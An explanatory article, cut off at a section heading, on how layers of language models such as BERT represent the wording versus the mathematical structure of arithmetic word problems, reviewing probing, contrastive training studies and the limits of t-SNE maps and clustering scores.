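# Which layers of pretrained language models encode surface meaning and which encode abstract problem structure

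## Layers, wording and problem structure

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. It then revises all the vectors in a fixed series of steps called layers. Researchers can record the vectors after each layer. For most of a decade, they have tried to work out which layers encode a text's vocabulary, grammar and topic, and which encode the logical or mathematical relations it describes.

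Arithmetic word problems suit this work because their topic and their mathematics can vary independently. Two problems about apples can require different calculations, while two problems with hardly a word in common can require the same one. If a layer gives similar vectors to the apple problems, its vectors reflect surface meaning (the vocabulary, topic and story). If it gives similar vectors to the problems with the same calculation, its vectors reflect problem structure, the relations among the quantities that stay the same when the story changes.

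The wording of a problem can affect whether a model solves it. In *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) used a set of 85 algebra word problems to test five models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. They presented the same mathematics as a story, as symbols and as an equation spelled out in words. The models often solved one version and failed an equivalent one, although average accuracy differed only modestly between versions. This kind of test cannot show where in the model wording has its effect. That requires examining the hidden states, the vectors that a model holds for each token at each layer.

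### Four small problems

Four problems, built by crossing two stories with two structures, are enough to make most of the distinctions concrete.

| Problem | Text | Prototype equation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mia has 12 apples and eats 5. How many are left? | n1 - n2 | 7 |
| B | Mia has 12 apples and picks 5 more. How many does she have? | n1 + n2 | 17 |
| C | A tank holds 12 litres and loses 5. How many litres remain? | n1 - n2 | 7 |
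| D | A tank holds 12 litres and gains 5. How many litres does it hold? | n1 + n2 | 17 |

B keeps A's story but changes its structure, C keeps the structure but changes the story, and D changes both. The informative comparison is whether a layer's representation of A is more similar to its representation of B or of C.

A prototype equation is the solution equation with slots in place of the numbers, so that 12 - 5 becomes n1 - n2. The term comes from *Seeking Patterns, Not just Memorizing Procedures* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a study of BERT on word problems. Other papers, such as the review *Foundation of Intelligence* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), use the terms "equation template" or "template expression". Early rule-based solvers worked by filling the slots of such templates. According to *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?* (Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues,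 2022), a main difficulty for later solvers is that two problems with very similar wording may differ entirely in their mathematics.

The prototype equation is a convenient but rather coarse measure of structure. "Mia has 12 apples and Tom has 5. How many more does Mia have?" has the same equation as A, n1 - n2, although it compares two amounts and A describes apples being eaten. "Mia eats 5 of her 12 apples" describes the same event as A, but its equation is n2 - n1 if the slots follow the order of the numbers in the text. Two problems can also share only part of their structure. In an example from Li and colleagues, Frank earns n1 dollars mowing lawns, spends n2 on mower blades and wants to buy games at n3 dollars each. The equation, (n1 - n2)/n3, contains A's subtraction, so they count the two problems as related.

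The four problems have two weaknesses. They all use 12 and 5, so the numbers in the text cannot explain why a layer groups one pair and separates another, but the answers could, since A and C both come to 7. The verbs could also explain it. "Eats" and "loses" both suggest a decrease, so a layer might group A and C by the meaning of one word without encoding how the quantities relate. A rigorous test has to vary the numbers and the verbs as well.

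### Origins in the psychology of problem solving

The contrast between surface and structure entered cognitive science through studies of people. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them. Participants sorted the problems without pencil and paper. Both groups made about the same number of piles (8.4 and 8.6 on average), but the undergraduates grouped problems about rotating things or blocks on inclined planes, while the doctoral students grouped problems that fall under the same law, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law. Chi and colleagues defined surface structure as the objects, physics terms and physical configuration described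 in a problem, and deep structure as the law that applies to it.

Their second study used the same design as the table above, with 20 new problems in which surface features were roughly crossed with physical laws, including a pair that was identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted the problems by surface features, a physics professor sorted them almost entirely by law, and a fourth-year undergraduate used a mixture of the two. This evidence comes from only a handful of individual sorts, and later work found a less sharp contrast. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts relied mostly on deep structure but did clearly worse when surface similarity was present.

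A more formal version of the distinction came from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In her account of analogy, Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, separates attributes, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). An analogy carries relations from one domain to another and drops the attributes, which is why an atom can be like the solar system without being yellow. Counting what two domains have in common then gives four kinds of comparison:

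- many attributes and many relations: literal similarity, as between A and a retelling of A with pears;
- few attributes and many relations: analogy, as between A and C;
- many attributes and few relations: mere appearance, roughly the case of A and B;
- few of either: anomaly, which A and D approach.

"Roughly" is needed because A and B share some relations. In both, Mia owns the apples and their number changes. Under Gentner's systematicity principle, relations that belong to a connected system matter more than isolated ones. In a word problem, that system links the starting amount, the change and the final amount.

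### How a transformer builds hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. BERT, the main model studied in the early work on layers, is a transformer from Google. Its base version has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state, and its large version has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*).

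Processing starts at layer 0, the input embedding, where BERT adds three learned vectors for each token. One represents the token itself, from a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, one represents its position in the text, and one marks which of two input sentences it belongs to. At this point the vector for "apples" is the same in A and B, because the word is in the same position in both and its vector doesn't yet contain any information about eating or picking.

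Each layer above has two parts. In the self-attention part, the layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of one token, say "5", with the keys of all the tokens it may draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d_k for the length of a key, the formula is

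softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

BERT-base runs twelve of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer. The second part of each layer is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens, so "eats" can affect the vector for "12", and the feed-forward network then transforms each token's updated vector.

Each part of a layer has a residual connection around it, which *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) calls a skip connection. The part adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. In the original design, a part that receives the vector x outputs LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where LayerNorm rescales the numbers. Information about the word "apples" can therefore travel from layer 0 to layer 12 unless some layer cancels it, so finding structure in the upper layers would not imply that information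 about wording is gone from them.

The original transformer had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. BERT keeps only the encoder, in which every token can draw on the text to its left and right. Models such as Llama and Qwen are decoder-only. They use a mask that gives later tokens zero attention weight, so each token can draw only on itself and the text before it. Problems A and B both begin "Mia has 12 apples and". In a decoder-only model, the hidden states for these five words are identical in the two problems at every layer, because the problems differ only in the text that follows. In BERT, they can differ from the first layer onward. A decoder-only model can therefore represent the subtraction in A only at "eats" or later.

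### Pretraining, fine-tuning and pooling

A model acquires its general knowledge of language in pretraining, from large amounts of unlabeled text. BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the model to predict the original tokens from the context. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source. Decoder-only models learn to predict the next token. None of these tasks supplies an equation, so if a pretrained layer groups A with C, it is because relations among quantities helped somewhat in predicting words.

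Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on one task, with labelled examples. For BERT, this means adding a small output component and then adjusting all the parameters, old and new, so every hidden state can change. Layer 9 of a BERT model fine-tuned to write equations therefore produces different vectors from layer 9 of the pretrained model, and training on the labels pushes the vectors for problems with the same equation together. Evidence from a fine-tuned model shows where fine-tuning put the structure, but not where pretraining had left it.

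BERT produces about fifteen vectors per layer for Problem A, including those for punctuation and special tokens, and a different number for Problem B. Comparing the problems therefore requires pooling, which reduces each problem's vectors to one. A researcher can average them or take the vector of [CLS], the special token that BERT places at the start of every input. For decoder-only models, the last token is the natural candidate because it is the only one that can draw on the whole text.

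The choice between [CLS] and the average affects the result, most visibly at layer 0. The [CLS] vector there is the same for every problem because its token and position never change, so every pair of the four problems has a cosine similarity of exactly 1. The average at layer 0 is little more than a list of the words in the text, so A and B start out close and A and C further apart. A graph of similarity against depth will therefore start with the similarly worded pair higher if it uses averages, and with all pairs equal if it uses [CLS], before the model has computed anything. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that BERT's final [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning. The average has a different drawback, which is that the researcher constructs it and the model itself may never compute it.

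### Three meanings of "a layer encodes X"

Papers on this subject often state that a layer encodes, represents or captures some property, but they do not always use these words in the same sense. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation into three levels: a state may carry information, it may hold that information in a usable form, or the system may actually use it. A slightly different division is more practical for the layers of a language model, because so much of the evidence consists of distances.

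Saying that a layer encodes X can mean that X can be decoded from it. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict X from the hidden states while the model stays frozen. The text of problem A determines its equation, so any layer that preserves the text, including layer 0, contains the structure in a trivial sense. The classifier has to be small because a powerful enough one could solve the word problem itself from layer 0. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the retina contain an object's identity, but that a simple, linear readout can recover it only after further processing.

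A stronger-sounding meaning is that X dominates the distances between the layer's vectors. Structure dominates if A is closer to C than to B, and wording dominates if A is closer to B. Evidence on this comes from cosine similarities of matched pairs, two-dimensional plots of the problems, and comparisons of all the pairwise similarities in a layer at once.

The third meaning is that the model uses X from that layer to produce its answer. Only an intervention tests this directly, in which the researcher changes the hidden state and measures the effect on the output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar criterion from Harding, under which a system has a representation only if it uses the information to perform its task.

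A toy case with invented numbers shows how these come apart. Suppose that at some layer the hidden state of the final question mark had just two coordinates. The first is 10 for apples and -10 for the tank. The second is 1 for subtraction and -1 for addition. The four problems then sit at

A = (10, 1), B = (10, -1), C = (-10, 1), D = (-10, -1).

The cosine similarity of A and B is 99/101, about 0.98, and that of A and C is about -0.98. The story accounts for 99% of the variance. A probe that uses the sign of the second coordinate still classifies every problem's structure correctly, even though distances alone would suggest that this layer encodes only wording.

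Whether the model uses the second coordinate depends on the layers above. If they take the operation from it, changing A's 1 to -1 changes the answer from 7 to 17. But they might equally take the operation from the hidden state of "eats", in which case the coordinate at the question mark is a by-product and changing it doesn't affect the answer. The story coordinate is much larger, but it may not affect the answer at all, so switching it from 10 to -10 could still give 7.

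A model can also use information that a linear probe fails to decode. For example, two coordinates might have the same sign for subtraction, (1, 1) or (-1, -1), and opposite signs for addition. No straight line separates the two operations, so a linear probe fails, but the feed-forward network in the next layer can separate them easily. Dominance and decodability are not fully independent, however. If every problem lies closer to problems with its own structure than to any others, a classifier that copies the nearest neighbour's label will succeed. Dominance in this strict sense therefore implies that the structure is decodable, but not that the model uses it.

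Real networks show the same gaps. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features at once, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. It got both right on every new input. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, so a plot of the main directions of variation showed clusters only for the easy feature. The experiments, which did not involve word problems, come from an earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which also covers transformers. A problem's topic is probably easier to pick up from its words than its equation is, so if the bias carries over, distances will tend to understate structure that a model computes correctly.

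Probe scores also mislead when they are used to compare the importance of different properties. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on a speech model and recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. They point out that this does not make the speaker more important to the representation, since the two scores have no common scale. They instead predict the hidden state from a set of known features, leave out one feature at a time, and record how much more of the variance goes unexplained. For the four problems, this would mean predicting each vector from its story and its equation, then comparing the increase in unexplained variance from dropping each one. The method measures how much a property shapes the vectors, but Shen and colleagues state that it is still observational.

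To test whether a model uses the information in a layer, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends selectively removing or changing that information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. The change needs to match the expectation because other changes are hard to interpret. If a researcher damages A's hidden state and the model answers 9, the layer evidently affected the answer, but the damage could have altered information about the numbers, the grammar or the operation. An answer of 17 would be much better evidence that the change had affected the problem's structure.

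## The word-problem experiment on BERT

Li and colleagues compared pairs like A and B with pairs like A and C at each layer of BERT. They released the study in 2021 and published it in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in May 2022. They concluded that BERT processes vocabulary in its lower layers and groups problems by prototype equation in its higher ones. But they had already trained the model to write equations, which limits how far their conclusion applies to BERT after pretraining alone.

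### The model and its training

Their model, BERT-TD, consists of a BERT-base encoder and a decoder that Xie and Sun designed in 2019. The decoder writes the solution equation as a tree, with operators at the branching points and numbers at the tips. The equation for the problem about Frank's mowing money is (n1 - n2)/n3, so the division sign is at the top. The minus sign is below it on the left, with n1 and n2 as its branches, and n3 is on the right.

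*Multi-View Reasoning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses a decoder of the same type and describes its steps. Each node of the tree starts with a target vector, which represents what that part of the equation has to compute. The decoder uses the target to form a weighted sum of the encoder's word vectors, then scores each operator and each number in the problem as a candidate for the node. If a number scores highest, that branch ends. If an operator scores highest, a small network turns the target into two new targets, one for each branch below, and the procedure repeats. For Frank's problem, the correct output sequence is /, -, n1, n2, n3.

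In BERT-TD, the decoder's first target comes from the [CLS] vector of BERT's top layer. The decoder has to choose a minus sign for A and a plus sign for B at its first step, so training directly shapes that vector.

Li and colleagues trained the model on two collections. Math23k contains about 23,000 Chinese elementary-school problems, and MathQA contains about 37,000 English multiple-choice problems. If y_k is the correct symbol at step k for problem p, the training loss is

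L_eq = -Σ_p log Π_k P(y_k | p)

which is small when the model gives high probability to every symbol of the correct equation. The loss contains no term for the distance between problems. Any grouping by equation in this first model is a side effect of learning to write equations.

### Three analyses of the encoder

For the first analysis, Li and colleagues plotted [CLS] vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors onto a plane and tries to keep near neighbours together. They coloured each point by its prototype equation. One set of plots showed the top layer at successive training epochs (passes through the training data), and another showed different layers of the best model, which came from epoch 43. Problems with the same equation clustered together as training went on, and the clustering was more pronounced in higher layers than in lower ones.

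These maps could not show the influence of wording, so for the second analysis the researchers collected 20 pairs of problems with similar vocabulary but different prototype equations, like A and B, and 20 pairs with the same prototype equation but different themes or scenarios, like A and C. This time they averaged the vectors of all the words in a problem instead of using [CLS]. They calculated the cosine similarity of each pair at each layer and averaged the results for each group.

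In the lower layers, the similarly worded pairs are more similar than the same-equation pairs. With depth, the similarly worded pairs gradually become less similar, while the same-equation pairs become more similar. This crossing pattern is the paper's main evidence about layers. Li and colleagues describe it as a trend and do not name a layer at which structure begins to outweigh wording.

The third analysis related the vectors to the model's accuracy. For each prototype equation, the researchers averaged the vectors of its problems to get a centre. They then measured how close each problem was to its own centre and grouped the problems by this value in intervals of 0.1. They call the measure cosine distance, but higher values mean closer, so it is a similarity. The model was wrong more often on problems far from their centre.

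### Contrastive training on equation trees

Li and colleagues took the third result as a reason to train the model to place problems with related equations close together. Contrastive training does this with triples, each made up of a base problem, a positive example that should end up close to it, and a negative example that should end up further away.

The positives are problems whose equation tree, or any subtree of it, has the same structure as the base problem's tree. A's positives include C, which has the same equation, and Frank's problem, which contains A's subtraction. The negatives have a tree with the same number of nodes but different operators. B is a negative for A because n1 + n2 and n1 - n2 both have three nodes. These negatives are harder to separate from the base problem than randomly chosen ones.

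The contrastive loss is

L_cl = Σ max(0, η + sim(e, e⁻) - sim(e, e⁺))

where e, e⁺ and e⁻ are the vectors for the base problem, the positive and the negative, sim is cosine similarity, and η is a margin that they set to 0.2. If the positive has a similarity of 0.7 and the negative 0.6, the loss is 0.1. It falls to zero once the positive leads by at least 0.2. The full training objective is L_eq + αL_cl, with α set to 5.

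The three vectors come from nodes in the decoder, not from a layer of BERT. When A is the base problem and Frank's problem is the positive, the loss pulls A's root towards the minus node in Frank's tree and does not involve the division node above it. BERT's layers change only because the error signal passes back through the decoder. The loss doesn't target any particular layer, so its success would not show which layer encodes problem structure.

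Some problems have no positive example, such as those whose answer is a single number with no operator, so the researchers trained first on the triples and then again on the original data. On Math23k, answer accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.2%, a gain of eight problems on the 1,000-problem test set. The standard error of each score from sampling alone is about 1.2 percentage points, although testing two models on the same problems allows a slightly more precise comparison. After the first stage, the contrastive model scored 82.5%, almost the same as the baseline, and the paper reports no baseline that also received a second round of training. On MathQA, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.3%.

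The gain was larger with multilingual BERT, which Li and colleagues trained on both collections together. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.9% on Math23k and from 73.5% to 76.3% on MathQA. For a Chinese problem, they took positive examples from the English collection and negative examples from the Chinese one, so the positive examples shared almost no vocabulary with the problem. They infer that the patterns are independent of language. That is plausible, but the multilingual baseline started almost two points below the Chinese-only model on Math23k, and much of the improvement there closed that gap.

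Some of the corrected errors are easy to interpret. In one problem, a pipe fills a tank in 30 minutes and another empties it in 90. The model added the two rates without contrastive training, as it would if both pipes filled the tank, but subtracted them after contrastive training.

All of these scores are now out of date. The survey by Sundaram and colleagues reported 85.4% for the best Math23k solver of the time. *Learning by Analogy* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reached 92.4% by giving Qwen2.5-72B eight solved examples with each problem. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) found that recent models, including GPT-5, solved standard word problems almost perfectly but still had trouble when the real-world situation made the obvious calculation wrong.

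### Later contrastive solvers

Other groups soon chose pairs differently. In *Textual Enhanced Contrastive Learning for Solving Math Word Problems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) objected that Li and colleagues had ignored the text when they chose examples. Shen and Liu's group selected positives that had the same equation but the least similar wording, and negatives that had very similar wording but a slightly different equation. The positives correspond to the A–C pairs and the negatives to the A–B pairs, but here they are used as training data.

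They also generated new examples from old ones. One method moves the question to the front of the problem and renumbers the quantities. The other swaps a known quantity with the unknown, which can change the equation while hardly changing the story. For example, A would become a problem about how many apples Mia ate if she started with 12 and has 7 left.

Their loss acts on the encoder's vector x for the whole problem. For a batch of N triples it is

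L_cl = -(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(cos(x_i, x_i⁺)/τ) / Σ_j (exp(cos(x_i, x_j⁺)/τ) + exp(cos(x_i, x_j⁻)/τ)) ]

where τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is low when a problem is closer to its own positive than to all the other positives and negatives in the batch.

Shen and colleagues' plain BERT solver scored 82.9% on Math23k, half a point above Li and colleagues' baseline. That difference is more than half the gain Li and colleagues got from contrastive training. Contrastive training with pairs from the original data raised the solver's accuracy to 84.1%, and adding generated examples to the pool raised it to 85.0%. In one problem, about rolling a rectangular sheet into a cylinder, the plain solver wrote an equation with π, although the area asked for is length times width. Shen and colleagues attribute the error to the word "cylinder". The contrastive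 solver got the problem right.

A much larger gain, from 55.5% to 69.5%, came on 400 Chinese problems chosen to mislead the solver through small changes in wording. However, the same two methods generated both these problems and the training examples. Contrastive training without generated examples reached only 57.2%, so most of the gain may come from training on those kinds of changes.

The two studies also got opposite results for partial matches. In the multilingual setting, Li and colleagues reached 83.9% with shared subtrees as positives and 82.3% with identical equations only. Shen and colleagues reached 84.1% with exact matches and 83.2% with a rule that accepted the nearest available equation. This may be because Li and colleagues align only the matching part of the tree, whereas Shen and colleagues apply their loss to whole-problem vectors, which pulls together two problems that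 still differ in the rest of their equations.

Liang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Analogical Math Word Problems Solving with Enhanced Problem-Solution Association*, instead treated two problems as analogous if their trees had the same top operator, or the same top two, because the top of the tree reflects the final goal of the calculation. Problem A and Frank's problem are not analogous by this rule, since one tree has a minus sign at the top and the other has a division sign. A small network scored pairs of encoder vectors, and training raised the score for analogous pairs and lowered it for the rest.

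| Study | What makes a positive pair | What the loss compares | Math23k accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Same tree or subtree | Decoder node vectors | 82.4% to 83.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | Same equation, dissimilar wording | Encoder vectors | 82.9% to 84.1% |
| Liang and colleagues | Same top one or two operators | Encoder vectors, through a scoring network | 84.7% to 85.3% |

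None of these later papers compares layers. Shen and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both present t-SNE maps in which contrastive training separates the groups more clearly, but each map shows only one set of vectors per model. Zhang and colleagues apply their contrastive loss even later, to partial equations built by two different decoders. These papers show that training can make an encoder's output reflect equations more strongly, but they provide little evidence about which layers do so before that training.

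### How far the layer result reaches

The training task explains much of what the t-SNE maps show. The decoder starts from the top [CLS] vector, so grouping these vectors by equation makes decoding easier. In the maps by epoch, the groups tighten as training continues, which supports this explanation. Fine-tuning therefore produced at least part of the structure in the top layer. Li and colleagues report no maps or similarity curves for BERT before fine-tuning, which could have shown how much of that structure was already there.

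Yang and colleagues found that many problems in MathQA are near-copies with different numbers, such as two questions about a "banker's gain" that differ only in the years and the amount. These problems have the same equation and nearly the same wording, so when a map groups them together, the colours cannot show which of the two is responsible.

The similarity curves are better evidence, since each group of pairs matches on one property and differs on the other. They also average the word vectors, which are not the decoder's starting point, although a decoder of this type does use them in later steps. But the maps use [CLS] and the curves use averages, so agreement between them is not a replication. Averaging also meant that the similarly worded pairs were bound to start with high similarity.

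Li and colleagues used only forty pairs in all and do not describe how they chose them. The same-equation pairs may also share verbal cues, as A and C do, which could partly explain the rising curve.

The most useful addition would have been a third curve, for unrelated pairs like A and D. The vectors in a layer can all point in similar directions, which makes even unrelated texts score as similar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for same-equation pairs and from 0.45 to 0.73 for unrelated pairs over the same layers. Nearly all of the first increase would then have nothing to do with equations. The two published curves move in opposite directions, so a drift that affected all pairs equally can't be the whole explanation, because it would have raised both. But the two curves alone don't show how much of the rise is specific to shared equations.

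Qu and Gomes (2026) make a similar comparison in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* for Llama-3.3-70B, a decoder-only model with 80 layers. They used 1,200 problems that the model solved correctly, built from 75 templates, and recorded the hidden state just before the answer. At layer 22, pairs from different templates became less similar, while the similarity of pairs from the same template stayed level. The same-template pairs alone would have suggested that nothing changed at that layer. Because these pairs share the story as well as the equation, this comparison cannot separate wording from structure as A, B and C do.

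The causal wording is the least secure part of the conclusion. Li and colleagues write that lexical semantics "affects problem-solving at lower layers", but their similarity curves contain no information about the model's answers, and they did not intervene on the hidden states. By contrast, Qu and Gomes copied hidden states from one problem into a version that needed an extra operation and measured the effect on the answer's probability.

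The third analysis does relate a problem's distance from its group's centre to whether the model solves it, but only as a correlation. A long or unusual problem might be both hard to solve and far from its centre, without the distance causing the error. After contrastive training, the model also did well on problems whose closeness to their centre was only 0.6 to 0.8, which counts against explaining errors by this distance alone. Li and colleagues suggest that these problems were no longer easy to confuse with problems of another type. If so, distance from the wrong groups matters at least as much as distance from the right one.

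The experiment shows only that, for these 40 pairs, similarity between averaged vectors in a BERT model fine-tuned to write equations depends mostly on wording in the lower layers and increasingly on shared equations in deeper layers. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) supports the part about wording. It grouped word vectors into clusters at each layer and found that the number of clusters based on shared strings of letters fell steadily with depth.

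The claim about structure has weaker support outside fine-tuned solvers. Yang and colleagues used BGE, a general-purpose encoder for text retrieval, to search for problems similar to one about the prices of two book series. BGE returned other problems about books, with different equations. After they trained it contrastively on about 5,000 Math23k problems with known equations, it returned problems on other subjects that needed the same calculation. BGE differs from a newly pretrained BERT because its developers had already trained it to match texts by meaning. But its final-layer vectors reflected topic until it was trained on equations, so depth alone is not enough to make an encoder group problems by structure.

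## What t-SNE maps and cosine similarity can show

Li and colleagues' evidence about BERT's layers comes from t-SNE maps and cosine similarity curves. Both methods reduce a problem's 768-number vector to something that can be plotted, and both distort the result. These distortions are now fairly well understood, so readers can work out which features of the published maps and curves are good evidence.

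### How t-SNE draws a map

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the method as a way to draw high-dimensional data on a plane. The algorithm first turns distances into probabilities. For problem i, the probability of picking problem j as a neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(-d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(-d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

where d_ij is the Euclidean distance between the two vectors, the sum covers all the other problems, and σ_i controls how fast the probability falls with distance.

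The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each problem. If 30 neighbours were equally likely and the rest had probability zero, the perplexity would be 30. Typical values are between 5 and 50. The algorithm searches for the σ_i that gives each problem the chosen perplexity, so σ_i is small where problems are dense and large where they are sparse. It then combines the two conditional probabilities for each pair into one similarity, p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/(2n), where n is the number of problems.

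Next, it scatters the problems at random on a plane and gives each pair of points a similarity there too:

q_ij = (1 + r_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + r_kl²)⁻¹

where r_ij is the distance on the plane and the sum covers all pairs. This is a Student t-distribution, the "t" in the name, and it falls off much more slowly than the bell curve in the first formula. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be equally far from one another, which is impossible on paper, and without a correction the points crowd together in the middle of the map.

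The t-distribution falls off more slowly than a bell curve, which lets less similar points move outwards on a t-SNE map. With a bell curve, exp(-r²), two points have half the similarity of coinciding points at a distance of 0.83, and a hundredth of it at about 2.1. With the t-distribution, those distances are 1 and about 10. Close neighbours stay roughly where they were, while less similar points end up more than four times as far away. Some of the white space between clusters on any t-SNE map comes from this choice of formula.

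Finally, the algorithm moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities, which it measures with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

C = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

The loss is high when the map places near neighbours far apart and low when it places distant problems close together, so the map is more reliable about neighbours than about anything else. Van der Maaten and Hinton also multiplied every p_ij by 4 during the first 50 of their 1,000 steps. This pulls points into tight, widely spaced clusters that can move past one another.

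t-SNE does not use the labels to position the points, so when points of one colour cluster on Li and colleagues' maps, the clustering comes from the vectors.

### Sizes, gaps and clumps on a map

t-SNE does find clusters that exist. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that it recovers them when they are well separated in the original space. A reader of a map has to reason in the other direction, from clusters on the page to clusters in the vectors, and that inference is much weaker.

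Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran the algorithm on artificial data whose arrangement they knew. Two clusters appeared about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out as the other, because σ_i adapts to the local density. They also tried three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the spacing well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried reproduced the spacing. At a perplexity of 2, 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions formed distinct clumps.

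Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that for any data set with clusters, there is another with almost no separation between its clusters that produces exactly the same maps at every perplexity. This is because adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator in the formula for p(j|i) by the same factor, exp(-C/2σ_i²), which cancels.

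For example, suppose problems with the same equation are 1 apart and problems with different equations are 2 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to each gives 101 and 104, or distances of 10.05 and 10.20. The problems are now almost equally far apart, but the map still has the same clearly separated groups.

Something similar could happen inside a language model if each problem's vector gained a component for its particular names and numbers, with length r and perpendicular to everything else. Every squared distance between vectors would grow by 2r², but the map would not change, however large r became. Bergam and colleagues point out that this property may help filter out noise. But it also means that a tight group on the map may reflect only a tiny part of the distance between the vectors.

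The map still reflects the order of each problem's neighbours, which is the same in the two data sets. If colours are mixed on one layer's map and separate on another's, this is reasonable evidence that the nearest neighbours have changed from problems with other equations to problems with the same equation. Li and colleagues also report that the gathering becomes more obvious with depth. That may well be right about which problems are neighbours, but the maps cannot show that the groups became more strongly separated.

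Even the neighbours on a t-SNE map are less reliable when all the distances are nearly equal, which is common in high dimensions. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by about 1% and got maps with completely different shapes. They also mapped 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, using vectors from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Adding 220 specially placed points roughly halved the separation of the topics on the map, although the articles' vectors had not changed. t-SNE also tends to place outliers among the other points, so a word problem that the model represents very differently from the rest could look ordinary on the map.

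### Clustering scores in the original space

The usual check is to calculate a score from the full vectors and use the map only as an illustration. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, recommend this for words with several senses. Their toolkit uses the silhouette score, which compares each item's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

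(b - a) / max(a, b)

The score, averaged over all items, lies between -1 and 1. In the example with distances of 1 and 2, it is 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances lowers it to about 0.015 but leaves the map exactly the same.

The Calinski-Harabasz index uses variance instead. If B is the sum of squared distances from the group centres to the overall centre, counted once for each problem, and W is the sum of squared distances from the problems to their own group's centre, then for n problems in k groups the index is

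[B / (k - 1)] / [W / (n - k)]

To compute normalised mutual information, a clustering algorithm first groups the vectors without using the labels. The score then measures how much a problem's cluster reveals about its equation. One common version is 2I / (H_clusters + H_equations), where I is the mutual information between clusters and equations and H is the entropy of each. This score runs from 0 to 1. Raw mutual information can exceed 1, as Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) note about their own measure in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*. The size of raw mutual information depends on how many groups there are and how evenly they divide the items.

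The scores are easy to compare in the toy layer from the beginning, where A = (10, 1), B = (10, -1), C = (-10, 1) and D = (-10, -1). The first coordinate depends on the story and the second on the equation.

| Score | Grouped by story | Grouped by equation |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.90 | -0.45 |
| Calinski-Harabasz | 200 | 0.02 |
| Normalised mutual information, two clusters | 1 | 0 |

All three scores favour the story over the equation, even though the sign of the second coordinate identifies the equation without error. The scores avoid the map's distortions, but they still measure distance, which doesn't show whether the equation can be read from the coordinates.

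Normalised mutual information also depends on the number of clusters. If the algorithm puts each of the four problems in its own cluster, the score is 0.67 for both the story and the equation, even though no problems have been grouped together. Researchers who use many small clusters therefore need to compare the score with one for shuffled labels, which here would also be 0.67.

The silhouette and Calinski-Harabasz scores don't change if every distance in a layer doubles, so layers with longer vectors get no advantage. A fixed distance threshold doesn't adjust for scale in this way, so Jiang and colleagues set their thresholds as percentiles within each layer. When there are three or more groups, the silhouette score uses only the nearest other group. Marques and colleagues warn that adding problems of the form n1 - n2 - n3 could therefore lower the score of the n1 - n2 group without moving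 any of its members, so they score two groups at a time.

### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

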